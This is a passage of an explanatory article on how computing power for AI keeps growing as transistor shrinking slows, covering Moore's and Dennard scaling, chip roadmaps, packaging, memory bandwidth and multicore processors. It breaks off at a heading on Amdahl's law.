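# After transistor shrinking: parallel and specialised chips, better software and large datacentres as sources of computing power for AI

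## What did shrinking transistors provide, and what has slowed?

A transistor is an electrically controlled switch, and a modern computer chip is a piece of silicon with billions of them. Manufacturers began making transistors smaller in the 1960s, and for about forty years nearly every reduction in size also made them faster, cheaper and more energy-efficient. Computing power grew exponentially, mainly because of this shrinking. Shrinking has since slowed. Its benefits faded at different times, and the number of transistors on a chip is still growing. The largest artificial intelligence (AI) models take enormous amounts of calculation to build, so AI developers increasingly rely on other sources of computing power: denser packaging, chips that do many calculations at once, chips built for a narrow task, better software, better AI methods and very large datacentres.

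### What a transistor does

In the common metal-oxide-semiconductor (MOS) transistor, current can flow between two terminals, the source and the drain. A third terminal, the gate, lies over the channel between them, separated from it by a thin layer of insulator. The transistor conducts when the gate voltage is above a certain level, the threshold voltage, and is off, or nearly off, below it. A few transistors wired together make a logic circuit, such as one whose output is 1 only if both its inputs are 1. Enough logic circuits make a machine that adds, multiplies and stores data.

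Since the mid-1980s most processors have used an arrangement called CMOS, in which transistors work in complementary pairs. One connects the output wire to the supply voltage, the other connects it to ground, and the two never conduct at the same time. As the National Research Council's *Power Is Now Limiting Growth in Computing Performance* (2011) explains, such a circuit uses almost no energy while it holds a value. It uses energy when the value changes, because the wire and the transistors attached to it have to charge up. Each change costs roughly C V², where V is the supply voltage and C is the capacitance, the amount of charge that the wire takes up per volt. With f changes per second, the power is

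P = C V² f.

Smaller transistors lower C because the wires between them are shorter. Shrinking also lowered the cost of each transistor, because the cost of making a chip depended mostly on its area and hardly at all on the number of components on it. Fitting twice as many transistors on the same area cut the cost of each by about half.

### Moore's law

The economic side came first. In *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*, Moore (1965), then director of research at Fairchild Semiconductor, explained that putting more components on a chip spreads the cost of the silicon and its package, but beyond some number, defects spoil so many chips that the cost per component rises again. In 1965 the cost per component was lowest at about 50 components per chip. That number had been doubling roughly every year, and Moore expected it to keep doubling for another ten years, reaching 65,000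 by 1975. He extrapolated from five data points, according to the Computer History Museum's *1965*, a short history of the prediction.

The trend held well enough that ten years later Moore, by then at Intel, could separate its causes. In *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics*, Moore (1975) attributed a factor of about 20 in the growth of components per chip since 1959 to larger chips, about 32 to finer lines, and the remaining factor of about 100 to better circuit and device design, mainly wasting less of the surface on isolation and wiring. Shrinking was therefore not the largest contributor at first. But Moore saw little room left for design improvements and expected only another factor of four from them. He therefore revised his forecast to a doubling in the number of components every two years by the end of the 1970s. People now quote Moore's law in this form, and it stayed true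 partly because chip companies came to treat it as a schedule to keep.

### Why smaller transistors did not run hotter

In *Design of Ion-Implanted MOSFET's with Very Small Physical Dimensions*, Dennard, Gaensslen and colleagues (1974) showed how to put more transistors on a chip without a proportional increase in heat. Their method divides the voltages and every dimension of the transistor, including the thickness of the insulator, by a factor κ, and multiplies the concentration of impurities in the silicon by κ. The electric field inside the transistor then stays the same, so the device behaves like a miniature of the old one. They tested this by building transistors with κ = 5, which reduced the insulator's thickness from 100 to 20 nanometres. The measured current curves of the two sizes nearly coincided once rescaled by five.

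The effects of shrinking follow from the power equation. κ was about 1.4 for a typical generation of chips. In the ideal case, known as Dennard scaling, capacitance and voltage each fall by a factor of 1.4. The charge to be moved, C times V, therefore falls by a factor of 1.4², while the current falls by only 1.4, so the transistor switches 1.4 times faster. The table compares Dennard scaling with a generation in which everything shrinks except the voltage.

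| Change per generation (κ = 1.4) | Voltage shrinks too | Voltage stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Capacitance, C | × 0.7 | × 0.7 |
| Supply voltage, V | × 0.7 | × 1 |
| Switching frequency, f | × 1.4 | × 1.4 |
| Energy per switch, C V² | × 0.36 | × 0.7 |
| Power per transistor, C V² f | × 0.5 | × 1 |
| Transistors per unit area | × 2 | × 2 |
| Power per unit area | × 1 | × 2 |

When voltage fell as transistors shrank, a manufacturer could double the number of transistors and raise the clock speed by 40% without increasing the chip's power draw. With fixed voltage, the same step doubles the heat from each square millimetre. Even without the increase in clock speed, that heat rises by 40%.

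Real chips never followed the ideal exactly. *Scaling, Power, and the Future of CMOS* (Horowitz, Alon and colleagues, 2005) traced the supply voltage of microprocessors over twenty years. The voltage stayed at 5 volts until the mid-1990s to keep systems compatible, then fell in proportion to the size of the smallest features until chips reached the 130-nanometre generation in the early 2000s. Power per unit area still rose about thirtyfold over the twenty years. Designers had been roughly doubling the clock speed each generation, while faster transistors alone would have raised it by a factor of only 1.4. They got the rest by dividing the work into smaller steps, so that less was done in each clock cycle. Part of the power problem was therefore the industry's own choice, but designers could not undo the other part, the end of the fall in voltage.

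Dennard and colleagues had already pointed to the cause in 1974. A transistor below its threshold voltage still leaks a little current, because heat gives some electrons enough energy to cross the barrier. How sharply the leakage falls as the barrier rises depends on temperature, which does not fall as transistors shrink. By the National Research Council's figures, each 100-millivolt cut in the threshold voltage multiplies the leakage by about ten. Leakage was too small to matter when thresholds were around 800 millivolts, but lowering them to 300 millivolts multiplies it by about 100,000. By the 90-nanometre generation, leakage was a noticeable share of a chip's power, and the threshold almost stopped falling.

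The supply voltage then had to stop falling as well. In *The Future of Computing Performance*, Fuller and Hill (2011) put the lowest useful threshold voltage at 0.2 to 0.3 volts and the supply voltage at three or more times that, so the supply can't go below about 0.8 to 0.9 volts. If the supply voltage had kept falling with feature size at the old rate, a 22-nanometre chip would have run on 0.22 volts, too little to switch its transistors on properly.

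### What "the end of Moore's law" can mean

Jensen Huang, the head of the chip designer Nvidia, has said that Moore's law "has finished". *The pace of progress 4 years later*, a forum post on hardware forecasts, contrasts his remark with an industry roadmap that still lists further steps, several of them delayed. Whether he is right depends on which of four quantities he means.

Clock speed stopped rising first. Single-processor performance had grown by more than 50% a year for 16 years, and Fuller and Hill date the plateau to about 2004. The immediate obstacle was heat, because processors had reached the limit of air cooling, which the National Research Council put at about 130 watts per chip. Manufacturers responded by putting several slower processors on one chip. The industry's 2009 roadmap projected that clock rates would at most double in each following decade, whereas they had once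 doubled in a single chip generation.

Improvements in energy per operation slowed at nearly the same time and for the same reason. Voltage began to stall at the 130-nanometre generation, and the usual date for the end of Dennard scaling is about 2006. The energy per switch kept falling because capacitance still shrinks, but the table shows that the reduction per generation dropped from 64% to 30%. Stanford Emerging Technology Review's *Semiconductors* (2026) makes the stronger claim that the energy and cost advantages of scaling "have nearly stopped". High-end chips now draw more power. An Nvidia B200 processor dissipates about a kilowatt, and a rack of 72 dissipates about 120 kilowatts, which only liquid cooling can remove.

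The fall in cost per transistor was the next trend to slow. Costs fell roughly as Moore had predicted until about 2012 and then levelled off, according to the Stanford review. This is arguably the slowdown closest to Moore's 1965 argument, which concerned the cheapest way to make a component. The evidence is thinner than for the other slowdowns, because the Stanford figures come from a 2019 presentation by Steve Mollenkopf of the chip company Qualcomm and run only to about 2016, and manufacturers do not publish what a transistor costs them. There is less doubt that newer generations of chips cost more to make per unit of area.

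Growth in transistor density, the quantity most people have in mind, has slowed least. The Stanford review dates the start of the difficulty to "over a decade ago", when drawing everything smaller was no longer enough and manufacturers began to build transistors upwards. The names of manufacturing generations, or process nodes, also stopped matching physical sizes. The smallest feature of a 130-nanometre chip measured 130 nanometres, but no part of a transistor made with a recent "3 nm" process is that size, so nobody can work out a chip's density, speed or energy use from the name.

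The computer architect John Hennessy (2020) showed that the transistor density of Intel's processors was about a factor of ten below what Moore's law predicted. Intel may not represent the industry, however, because it lost its lead in manufacturing, and TSMC of Taiwan now makes about 90% of the world's advanced chips. *What's next for computing?* (Koomey, 2026), published in October 2026, uses a wider sample to graph transistors per chip for central processing units (CPUs, the general-purpose processors in ordinary computers) from 1975 to 2025. The graph shows the geometric mean for each year and a regression line through all fifty years, alongside a line that doubles every two years. Koomey concludes that Moore's law is "definitely slowing".

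The graph's single regression line gives an average rate over fifty years, so it cannot show when growth slowed. The graph also counts transistors per chip, which manufacturers can raise by making the chip larger, as Moore's own breakdown of 1975 showed. Growth in density may therefore have slowed more than growth in the count. The data to settle this are in a database of CPUs and graphics processors that Koomey's firm has been building with colleagues at MIT. Outsiders cannot refit the trend until the database is released, which is due to happen at a supercomputing conference in November 2026. The MIT Processor DB website had listed a launch between late 2024 and early 2025, so the release is more than a year late.

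After 2006, manufacturers kept adding transistors by holding clock speeds nearly constant, leaving parts of the chip idle at any moment and paying for better cooling. Each of these measures gives up some of the performance that the extra transistors would once have brought. *Dennard scaling a necessary condition for Moore's law* (2026), a blog post, argues that without Dennard's rules ever more transistors would eventually melt the chip. That holds if all of them switch at an ever higher rate.

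### The computing stack, and the terms of AI hardware

Engineers describe a computer as a stack of layers. The bottom layer is device physics, which covers the transistor and its materials. Logic circuits are above it. The next layer is architecture, which covers how designers arrange circuits into processors and memory, and the set of instructions the processors execute. System software comes next, including operating systems and compilers, which translate programmers' code into instructions. Algorithms and applications are at the top. Arena Magazine's *Teaching Sand to Think* counts about ten layers between the transistor and the web browser.

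Shrinking transistors improved the bottom of the computing stack, and everything above it benefited without anyone having to change it. A program written in 1990 ran faster on a machine bought in 1995. Improvements higher up don't automatically benefit every program. A chip with several processors speeds up only programs written to divide their work, and a chip designed for one kind of calculation doesn't speed up others. Koomey still sees room for improvement both in smaller switches and at the top of the stack, citing a 2020 paper by Leiserson and colleagues for the latter. He expects that achieving these improvements will require changes in organisation and business models as well as in technology.

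Computation for AI is measured in FLOPs, or floating-point operations. One FLOP is a single operation, such as an addition or multiplication, on two numbers stored with a movable decimal point, and FLOP/s is the number of these operations performed per second. The number format is how the machine stores each number, chiefly how many bits it uses. FP64, which scientific simulation often needs, uses 64 bits, and the shorter formats use 32, 16, 8 or 4. An FP16 number takes half the memory of an FP32 number and the circuit that multiplies it is smaller and faster, but it is less precise. A speed in FLOP/s therefore means little without the format. In *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026) criticise "Huang's law", a popular account of Nvidia's progress, for comparing older chips in FP16 with newer ones in FP4. The rate of progress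 it gives is nearly double the rate they find when they hold the format constant.

An accelerator is a chip built for a narrow class of calculations. The most widely used in AI is the graphics processing unit (GPU), originally designed for drawing images. *Lincoln AI Computing Survey (LAICS) and Trends* (Reuther, Michaleas and colleagues, 2025) is a running survey of commercial accelerators. Accelerators suit AI because most of the work in a modern model consists of multiplying large tables of numbers, and the many multiplications involved can be done at the same time. This is true of both training, in which a developer adjusts the model's internal numbers using a vast body of examples, and inference, in which somebody runs the finished model to get an answer. Training compute is the total number of operations used in training.

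People who forecast AI progress watch these quantities because large models need so much training compute and developers have improved models largely by using more of it. Many combine training compute with the gains from better methods into one figure, called effective compute. Del Sozzo and colleagues cite estimates that the computing demand of large models doubles every 6 to 10 months. The FP16 speed of Nvidia's best datacentre GPUs doubled every 1.43 years between the mid-2000s and 2025, faster than Moore's law, though their prices and power use also rose. At those rates, demand grows 12- to 64-fold in three years, while the speed of a chip grows about fourfold. The remaining factor of roughly 3 to 15 has to come from buying more chips, running them for longer or using shorter number formats.

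## How much denser can chips and chip packages still become?

If the industry keeps to its own plans, logic circuits will be about three times denser by the late 2030s, mostly because manufacturers will rearrange transistors instead of shrinking them. Putting more silicon into one package has recently added more transistors to each AI accelerator than increasing density has. Memory lags behind in both cases. The circuits that hold data on a chip have almost stopped shrinking, and the wires that bring data in from outside can't deliver it as fast as the circuits can use it.

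### What remains of shrinking

The FinFET, the previous leading type of transistor, has a channel shaped like an upright fin, and the gate covers three of its sides. In a gate-all-around transistor, the channel is a stack of thin horizontal sheets, and the gate surrounds every sheet. This gives the gate better control over the current, so the transistor leaks less when it is off and designers can make it shorter. TSMC and Intel now mass-produce these transistors, but the change has increased density only a little. TSMC says N2, its first gate-all-around process, is about 15% denser than the "3 nm" generation before it and uses 25 to 30% less power at the same speed.

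The next change moves the power supply to the back of the chip. An Nvidia B200 draws a kilowatt at roughly one volt, so something like a thousand amperes must reach its transistors. In the usual design, this current loses energy as it passes down through 15 or more layers of wiring, and the power lines take up space that signal wires could use. With backside power delivery, the manufacturer bonds the wafer to a carrier, grinds away most of the silicon underneath and runs the power lines there. Intel already does this in its 18A process. It expects to mass-produce a second version in 2028, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel 14A moves closer to production as PDK 0.9 becomes available*. TSMC planned to have its first such process, A16, ready for production in the second half of 2026, according to *0.3奈米技術 2038年實現…台積龍頭地位難撼動*, a report by Taiwan's 聯合新聞網. TSMC promises 7 to 10% more density from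 A16 than from an improved version of its N2 process. Moving the power lines provides this gain only once, and the thinned silicon spreads heat less well.

The largest remaining step is the complementary field-effect transistor, or CFET. CMOS circuits need two types of transistor, n and p, which now sit side by side. A CFET stacks one on top of the other. Mujtaba, in *Sub-1nm Process Technology Won't Arrive Till 2034, Logic Roadmap Highlights 2D FETs*, puts the density of CFETs at 1.6 to 1.8 times that of gate-all-around designs. The density doesn't double because the lower transistor still needs its own electrical contacts.

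Making the lower transistor work is the hard part. imec, a research centre in Leuven, Belgium, that develops chip technology with TSMC, Intel, Samsung and others, is pursuing two methods. One builds both levels in a single sequence of steps, which requires cutting and filling very deep, narrow structures. The other patterns each level separately, but requires flipping the wafer twice, which distorts it and spoils the alignment. *CFET technology moving forward, backed by integration efforts and DTCO studies*, an imec report from September 2026, describes a new way of contacting the lower transistors from the back that raised their current fivefold and the share that worked from 45% to 85%. That share is still far too low for a product, because a circuit of ten such transistors would work only about one time in five, and a processor has tens of billions. TSMC has shown better evidence of progress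 with ring oscillators, which are CFET test circuits of about 1,000 transistors that run only if every stage in the loop switches.

### The imec roadmap

imec publishes a roadmap of future process nodes, which it updated in May 2026. Always Be Curious' *Decoding imec's new industry roadmap for Logic innovation* (2026) follows it from N2 to a node called A2 in about 2041. The A stands for ångström, a tenth of a nanometre. As node names aren't measurements, the roadmap also gives two real dimensions. The gate pitch is the distance from one transistor gate to the next. The cell height is the height of a standard cell, the prefabricated block of a few transistors from which designers assemble logic. Multiplying them gives the basic unit of area that a logic cell occupies. The table takes its dates and dimensions from Tom's Hardware's *Imec's 2026 roadmap details 0.3nm nodes by 2038, CFET transistors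 become viable*, and the last two columns follow by arithmetic.

| Node | Expected | Gate pitch (nm) | Cell height (nm) | Unit area (nm²) | Logic density, N2 = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| N2 | now | 48 | 132 | 6,336 | 1.0 |
| A14 | 2028 | 45 | 115 | 5,175 | 1.2 |
| A10 | 2030–31 | 42 | 98 | 4,116 | 1.5 |
| A7 | 2033 | 42 | 80 | 3,360 | 1.9 |
| A5 | 2035–36 | 42 | 64 | 2,688 | 2.4 |
| A3 | 2038 | 39 | 50 | 1,950 | 3.2 |

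The gate pitch stays at 42 nanometres for three nodes in a row. Nearly all of the later gain comes from shorter cells, which have room for fewer wires across them. An N2 cell fits six and an A3 cell fits three. Over the 12 years from 2026 to 2038, density grows by a factor of 3.2, or one doubling about every seven years. If it doubled every two years, it would grow 64-fold. The unit area is only a proxy, because real cells differ in width, and it leaves out any gain from stacking whole layers of circuits.

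The dimensions are more reliable than the dates. Press reports that put the first CFET node in 2034 draw on an earlier version of the roadmap, described by Mujtaba, which had A7 in 2034, A3 in 2040, A2 in 2043 and a last, unnamed node in 2046. Those years marked the end of development, with production to follow. The May version brought A7 forward to 2033. In November 2026 imec's chief executive, Patrick Vandenameele, said that CFETs would reach the market only in 2036, with the 0.5-nanometre generation, according to the Chinese news report 快科技's *跟韬定律一个方向！芯片上下堆叠，商用要等到2036年* (2026). The table already puts that generation, A5, in 2035 or 2036, so its date has hardly changed, but CFETs are now due one node later than before. imec's September article had allowed for this by listing stretched gate-all-around transistors as an option for A7. No manufacturer has announced a production date for CFETs.

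Earlier imec roadmaps were more optimistic. One, covered in Bits&Chips' *Imec's new roadmap extends to the angstrom age*, put A2 in 2036, five years earlier than the current version does. Xataka's *Los chips de 0,3 nm tienen fecha definitiva* reports that A3 slipped from 2035 to 2038 in little more than a year. A doubling every seven years may therefore also be optimistic.

The last step on the roadmap is to replace silicon with channels only a few atoms thick, because a thinner channel leaks less when the gate above it is very short. James (2026), in *Post-silicon era gets closer as industry giants crack the 2D transistor scaling*, reports that imec, ASML and TSMC made both types of transistor with these channels on a standard 300-millimetre wafer, and that 94% of them worked. The experiment showed that ordinary factory tools can handle the material, but the transistors' pitch was 50 nanometres,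 slightly wider than N2's, so they do not yet increase density.

### Memory cells and the cost of a transistor

The roadmap's density figures apply to logic. A processor also needs static random-access memory (SRAM), fast on-chip memory for the data it is about to use. Tom's Hardware's *Rapidus reportedly struggles to produce working SRAM on its 2nm node* (2026) describes the usual cell, which stores one bit with six transistors. Four form a loop of two inverters, each keeping the other in its present state, and two connect the loop to the wires used to read and write it. TSMC's densest cell measured 0.027 square micrometres at the "7 nm" node and 0.021 at "5 nm". It still measured 0.021 in the main version of "3 nm", although logic had become about 1.6 times denser.

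One reason is that designers made logic cells shorter by giving each transistor fewer fins and running fewer wires across the cell, but SRAM cells already used nearly the minimum of both. The other reason is random variation between transistors, which grows as they shrink because a few misplaced atoms then matter more. If the two halves of the loop in an SRAM cell differ too much, reading the cell can flip its value. A processor may have hundreds of millions of these cells, so a failure rate of one in a million would leave hundreds of bad ones. Gate-all-around transistors vary less, and TSMC fit roughly a tenth more SRAM into the same area with N2. CFETs may help again, and imec has proposed a CFET layout for A7 that it designed for both SRAM and logic.

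The cost per transistor depends on density and the price of a finished wafer. If a new process makes the wafer 25% more expensive and the transistors 25% denser, the cost per transistor stays the same. When density doubled with each node, manufacturers could raise wafer prices considerably and still sell cheaper transistors. The density gains in the table average about 27% per step, so transistors would stop getting cheaper if more expensive tools raised wafer prices by that much. TSMC's A13 process, a shrunken version of A14 planned for 2029, saves 6% of the area, so it lowers the cost per transistor only if the wafer price rises by less than about 6%.

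Wafer prices are secret too, but unconfirmed press reports have put a "3 nm" wafer at around $20,000 and an N2 wafer at around $30,000. If they are right, each transistor costs 30% more on N2 despite the 15% gain in density, even if both processes produce the same share of working chips. The rise would be steeper for SRAM. Wong, Koch and Chiang (2026) write in *Interconnects Beyond Copper, 1,000 CFETs, SK Hynix Next-Gen NAND, 2D Materials* that improvements in scaling, power and chip cost have "slowed to a crawl", but they give no figures. The evidence fits a plateau in cost per transistor since about 2012 better than a steady rise, because the reported prices include TSMC's profit margin, which a shortage can push up.

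### How far the energy per operation can fall

More transistors are useful only if the chip can power and cool them, so energy per operation matters as much as area. Physics sets a lower bound on one part of it. When a circuit erases a bit, two possible states become one, and the second law of thermodynamics requires the lost information to reappear as heat. The minimum is the Landauer limit:

E = kT ln 2,

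where k is Boltzmann's constant and T the absolute temperature. At room temperature this is about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. Ordinary logic erases information all the time. An AND gate, for instance, turns four possible pairs of inputs into one of two outputs. Reversible computing, which avoids erasure, could in principle go below the limit.

Today's circuits use far more energy per switch than the Landauer limit. A transistor and a short wire with a combined capacitance of 0.2 femtofarads, at 0.7 volts, use about 10⁻¹⁶ joules per switch (C V²), some 34,000 times the limit. Much of this gap will stay, partly because switches have to be reliable. Heat makes electrons jump an energy barrier of height E with a probability of roughly e^(−E/kT), which is one half when E equals the Landauer limit, kT ln 2. A large chip performs around 10²⁰ switches every second, and holding errors to one in 10²⁰ takes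 a barrier of about 46 kT, or 66 times the limit. Charging the wires also takes energy, however small the transistors get.

*Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) estimates the maximum energy efficiency of conventional chips. It adds up the minimum energy for switching transistors, charging the wires between them and leakage, using physical bounds, published estimates and data on real hardware. Its central estimate is 4.7 × 10¹⁵ FP4 operations per joule, about 200 times the efficiency of chips at the time. The estimate assumes CMOS circuits that erase bits in the usual way. It is a geometric mean over inputs that are uncertain by large factors, so the true maximum could be well above or below it. Even at the estimated maximum, each FP4 operation would use about 74,000 times the Landauer limit, because one operation involves many transistor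 switches and a lot of wire.

The factor of 200 also depends on the starting point. A B200 performs up to 9 × 10¹⁵ FP4 operations per second on a kilowatt, or 9 × 10¹² per joule, about 1/500 of the ceiling. The leading chips of early 2023 had no FP4 circuits, so their FP4 efficiency had to be inferred from other formats.

Better transistors alone would take decades to use up this room. TSMC says that its A14 process, due in 2028, will use up to 30% less power than N2 at the same speed, a 1.4-fold gain in efficiency. At that rate, a 200-fold gain would take about 15 generations, or more than 40 years at three years each. Over the next two decades, the pace of manufacturing is therefore more likely than the physical ceiling to limit energy efficiency, unless designers find large savings elsewhere, such as by moving data over shorter distances.

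### More silicon in one package

A lithography machine prints a chip by projecting a pattern through a mask, or reticle, and it can expose at most 26 by 33 millimetres at a time. This reticle limit of 858 mm² caps the size of an ordinary chip. The largest chips are already close to this limit, at slightly over 800 mm². Nvidia's H100, for example, is 814 mm². The next generation of lithography machines will halve the limit, because their lenses shrink the pattern twice as much in one direction. imec expects manufacturers to begin using these machines for the A14 generation of chips.

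#### Chiplets

Chiplets are separate chips that work together in one package as if they were a single larger chip. The B200 has 208 billion transistors on two chips, and the H100 has 80 billion on one. Both use versions of the same "4 nm" process. The second chip accounts for a factor of 2 in this 2.6-fold increase, and the remaining factor of only 1.3 comes from putting more transistors on each chip.

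Chiplets also reduce waste. If defects fall at random, the share of working chips is e^(−AD), where A is the area and D is the number of defects per unit of area. With 0.1 defects per square centimetre, 45% of 8 cm² chips are free of defects, compared with 82% of 2 cm² chips. A manufacturer can test the small chips first and package only those that work. SRAM, which gains almost nothing from the newest process, can also go on a separate chip made with a cheaper process. However, signals between chiplets use more energy than signals within a chip, and a fault in assembly can ruin every good chip in the package.

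#### Stacked memory

Accelerators keep most of their data in dynamic random-access memory (DRAM), which is denser than SRAM but slower. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is a stack of 8 to 16 DRAM chips connected by vertical wires through the silicon. It sits millimetres from the processor on an interposer, a slab of silicon that carries the wiring between them. The short distance makes it practical to connect them with many wires. An ordinary memory module has 64 data wires, while an HBM3E stack has 1,024 and a stack of its successor, HBM4, has 2,048. The B200's eight HBM3E stacks together supply 8 terabytes per second.

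Taller stacks are harder to make. If each layer bonds correctly 99% of the time, 89% of 12-layer stacks work, but only 85% of 16-layer stacks do. Heat from the bottom layers has to escape through the ones above, and DRAM loses its contents faster when hot. Only three companies, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, make HBM in large quantities.

#### Wafer-scale chips

The American company Cerebras doesn't cut the wafer into separate chips. Its WSE-3 is a single square of 46,225 mm² with 4 trillion transistors, 50 times as many as the H100. At 0.1 defects per square centimetre, a chip this size would have about 46 defects, so Cerebras builds in spare processor cores and routes the wiring around the broken ones. The machine draws about 20 kilowatts and needs its own liquid cooling.

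The main gain is in memory speed. Cerebras lists a bandwidth of 21,000 terabytes per second for the WSE-3's 44 gigabytes of SRAM, about 2,600 times that of the B200's HBM. But 44 gigabytes is small, and it stays small because SRAM has stopped shrinking. When Cerebras moved from the "7 nm" to the "5 nm" process, its chip's transistor count rose by 54% but its memory rose by only 10%, from 40 to 44 gigabytes. At 16 bits for each parameter, or adjustable number in a model, the memory can hold a model of 22 billion parameters. A larger model needs several wafers or slower external storage.

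#### Stacking logic

Manufacturers can also stack processors or SRAM directly on top of one another. The Chinese company Huawei has layered the logic in a phone chip, the Kirin 9050 Pro. 快科技 reports that this gives the chip 238 million transistors per square millimetre, 53.5% more than before. The imec roadmap projects the same increase from the two nodes after N2, though the two figures measure different things, and a phone chip produces only a few watts of heat.

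A B200 accelerator gives off about 60 watts of heat per square centimetre of processor. A second layer like it would double that figure, and heat from the layer farther from the cooler would have to pass through the other. Stacking suits SRAM and DRAM better than fast logic because memory uses less power per unit of area. imec's plan for the 2030s, called CMOS 2.0, therefore divides a chip into layers for logic, cache and power supply, and makes each with the process that suits it best.

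#### Packaging capacity

Advanced packaging is done in its own factories, and their capacity has limited how many accelerators Nvidia and its competitors can sell. TSMC's main process, CoWoS, mounts chips and HBM on an interposer. TSMC set out to double capacity in 2024 and again in 2025, but demand still exceeded supply. Larger packages make the shortage worse because fewer fit on each wafer. An interposer of 3.3 times the reticle limit covers about 2,800 mm², and a round 300-millimetre wafer holds only around 16 of them. TSMC has announced interposers of 9.5 times the limit for 2027, and a wafer would hold four or five of those. The number of packages per wafer falls faster than their area grows, because larger squares waste more of the wafer's edge. Total computing power may still rise, since each larger package does more. Several companies are developing rectangular panels to replace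 the round wafers.

### The memory wall

Peak speed has grown faster than memory bandwidth for decades, so processors increasingly wait for data. Computer architects call this the memory wall. The roofline model shows when it matters. A calculation's arithmetic intensity is the number of operations it performs for each byte it reads from memory, and its highest possible speed is

speed = the smaller of (peak FLOP/s) and (memory bandwidth × arithmetic intensity).

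The B200 has a peak of 4.5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s in FP8 and reads 8 × 10¹² bytes per second. A calculation therefore has to perform at least 563 operations for each byte it reads, or part of the chip will be idle.

Language models produce text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each token, the chip does one multiplication and one addition for nearly every parameter in the model. The parameters don't fit in the processor's SRAM, so the chip must read them all from HBM again for the next token. In FP8 each parameter takes one byte, so the arithmetic intensity is 2 operations per byte. The chip then runs at 2/563 of its peak, or 0.36%.

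For a model with 70 billion parameters, reading the parameters takes 8.75 milliseconds per token and the arithmetic takes 0.03 milliseconds. The table repeats the calculation for other number formats.

| B200, one user, 70 billion parameters | FP16 | FP8 | FP4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak (10¹⁵ FLOP/s) | 2.25 | 4.5 | 9 |
| Operations per byte needed to reach the peak | 281 | 563 | 1,125 |
| Operations per byte available | 1 | 2 | 4 |
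| Share of peak used | 0.36% | 0.36% | 0.36% |
| Most tokens per second | 57 | 114 | 229 |

Number formats with fewer bits produce text faster because the chip has less data to read from memory, but the chip still uses the same share of its peak FLOP/s because the peak rises in proportion. A chip with twice the FLOP/s and the same memory would not produce text any faster for this user. By Nvidia's figures, its newer Rubin chip reaches 50 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s in FP4 and reads 22 terabytes per second from memory. It produces text 2.75 times faster, but the share falls to 0.18% because peak FLOP/s has risen more than memory bandwidth.

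Companies that run these models avoid most of the waste by serving many users at once. The chip reads each parameter once and applies it to everyone's next token, so the arithmetic intensity grows with the number of users. On a B200, about 280 simultaneous users would be enough to reach the peak if parameters were the only data. But for every new token, the chip also has to read stored intermediate results from that user's conversation. Users can't share these results, which grow with the length of the conversation, so memory bandwidth limits the speed again when conversations are long. Memory bandwidth limits training less, because the chip processes thousands of tokens together and reuses each parameter for all of them.

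The imec roadmap addresses the problem by putting memory in the interposer, directly beneath the processor. Always Be Curious gives the planned memory density as 40 megabits per square millimetre at N2 and 300 at A2. A 2,800 mm² interposer filled entirely with the denser version would hold about 105 gigabytes, enough for the 70-billion-parameter model in FP8. Bandwidth would rise 200-fold between A14 and A2, to 2 terabytes per second per square millimetre. The roadmap currently schedules the A2 memory for 2041.

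## How far can parallel processing replace faster processors?

Adding processors works almost as well as making each one faster when a job splits into many independent pieces, but it doesn't help at all when every step needs the result of the step before. Most software lies somewhere in between. Training a neural network is close to fully divisible, so AI kept gaining computing power long after clock speeds had stalled. Writing a single answer is harder to divide because the steps must be done mostly in sequence.

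### The turn to several cores

Parallel processing had to make up for a large slowdown in processor improvement. Thompson (2020) puts the growth of microprocessor performance at 52% a year from 1994 to 2003, 23% until 2011, 12% until 2015 and 4% until 2018. If growth had stayed at 52%, a processor in 2018 would have been about 530 times as fast as one from 2003. At the actual rates it was about 9 times as fast. Most of the difference comes from clock speeds, which rose from 25 megahertz in 1985 to 3 gigahertz in 2002 and then stalled. At the earlier pace they would have reached about 270 gigahertz by 2018. Intel's i9-14900K, a desktop processor from 2023, reaches 6 gigahertz, and only one of its cores could hold that speed in the tests for jia.je's *SPEC CPU 2026 Workload Analysis (INT Rate)* (2026).

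A core is the part of a processor that executes a program's instructions, and until the mid-2000s a desktop processor had only one. Manufacturers still had more transistors available each generation, which they could have used to build a bigger core. A bigger core looks further ahead in the program for independent instructions it can execute at once, with no effort from the programmer. But such instructions get harder to find. According to the National Research Council, doubling the transistors in a core raised its speed by only about 50%, whereas adding a second core can double the work done.

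Big cores also use more energy per instruction. Built with the same manufacturing technology, Intel's Pentium 4 is about 6 times as fast as its older i486 but draws 23 times the power. A chip could run 23 cores like the i486 on the power of one Pentium 4 and do almost four times the work, if the work were divided among all 23. Intel turned to multicore designs in May 2004, according to *A Look Back at Single-Threaded CPU Performance* (2012).

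To use several cores, a program must be divided into threads, sequences of instructions that can run at the same time. Hennessy notes that the shift to multicore processors made programmers responsible for finding these threads. Threads that share data also need coordination. If two threads each add 1 to a counter that stands at 5, both may read 5 and write 6, so one addition is lost. The usual remedy is a lock, which makes one thread wait while the other updates the counter, so that part of the program runs serially.

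Some computer scientists doubted that ordinary software would ever use many cores. An article archived by Berkeley Lab reports a 2008 talk in which the computer architect David Patterson asked whether a laptop with 64 cores would do more everyday work than one with 32. "We'd all bet against that," he said, but he added that the industry had bet on it anyway.

### What the benchmarks measured

*There's plenty of room at the Top* (Leiserson, Thompson and colleagues, 2020) compares serial and parallel progress from 1985 to 2015. Its graph (also printed in MIT CSAIL's *if transistors can't get smaller, then software developers have to get smarter*) shows two benchmark scores and clock speed, all relative to a 1985 Intel processor. SPECint measures how fast a processor finishes a set of largely serial programs, and SPECint-rate measures parallel performance. The two scores rose together while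 processors had one core. After clock speeds levelled off, SPECint's growth slowed and it fell behind SPECint-rate.

However, the parallel score can overstate how much extra cores help. *The SPEC Benchmarks* explains that a rate test runs several copies of the same program at once. The copies don't need to exchange results, so an eight-core chip can score nearly eight times as much as a single core, even though each program takes as long as before. The score is a fair measure for a web server handling requests from thousands of people, but the SPECint line is a better guide to how quickly a single program will finish.

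Serial performance is still improving. The Shape of Code's *CPU frequency not relevant to SPEC benchmark performance* (2025) plots 9,161 results from 2017 to 2024 and shows that scores kept rising, possibly because of faster memory, larger caches and better prediction of which way a program will branch.

### Amdahl's law

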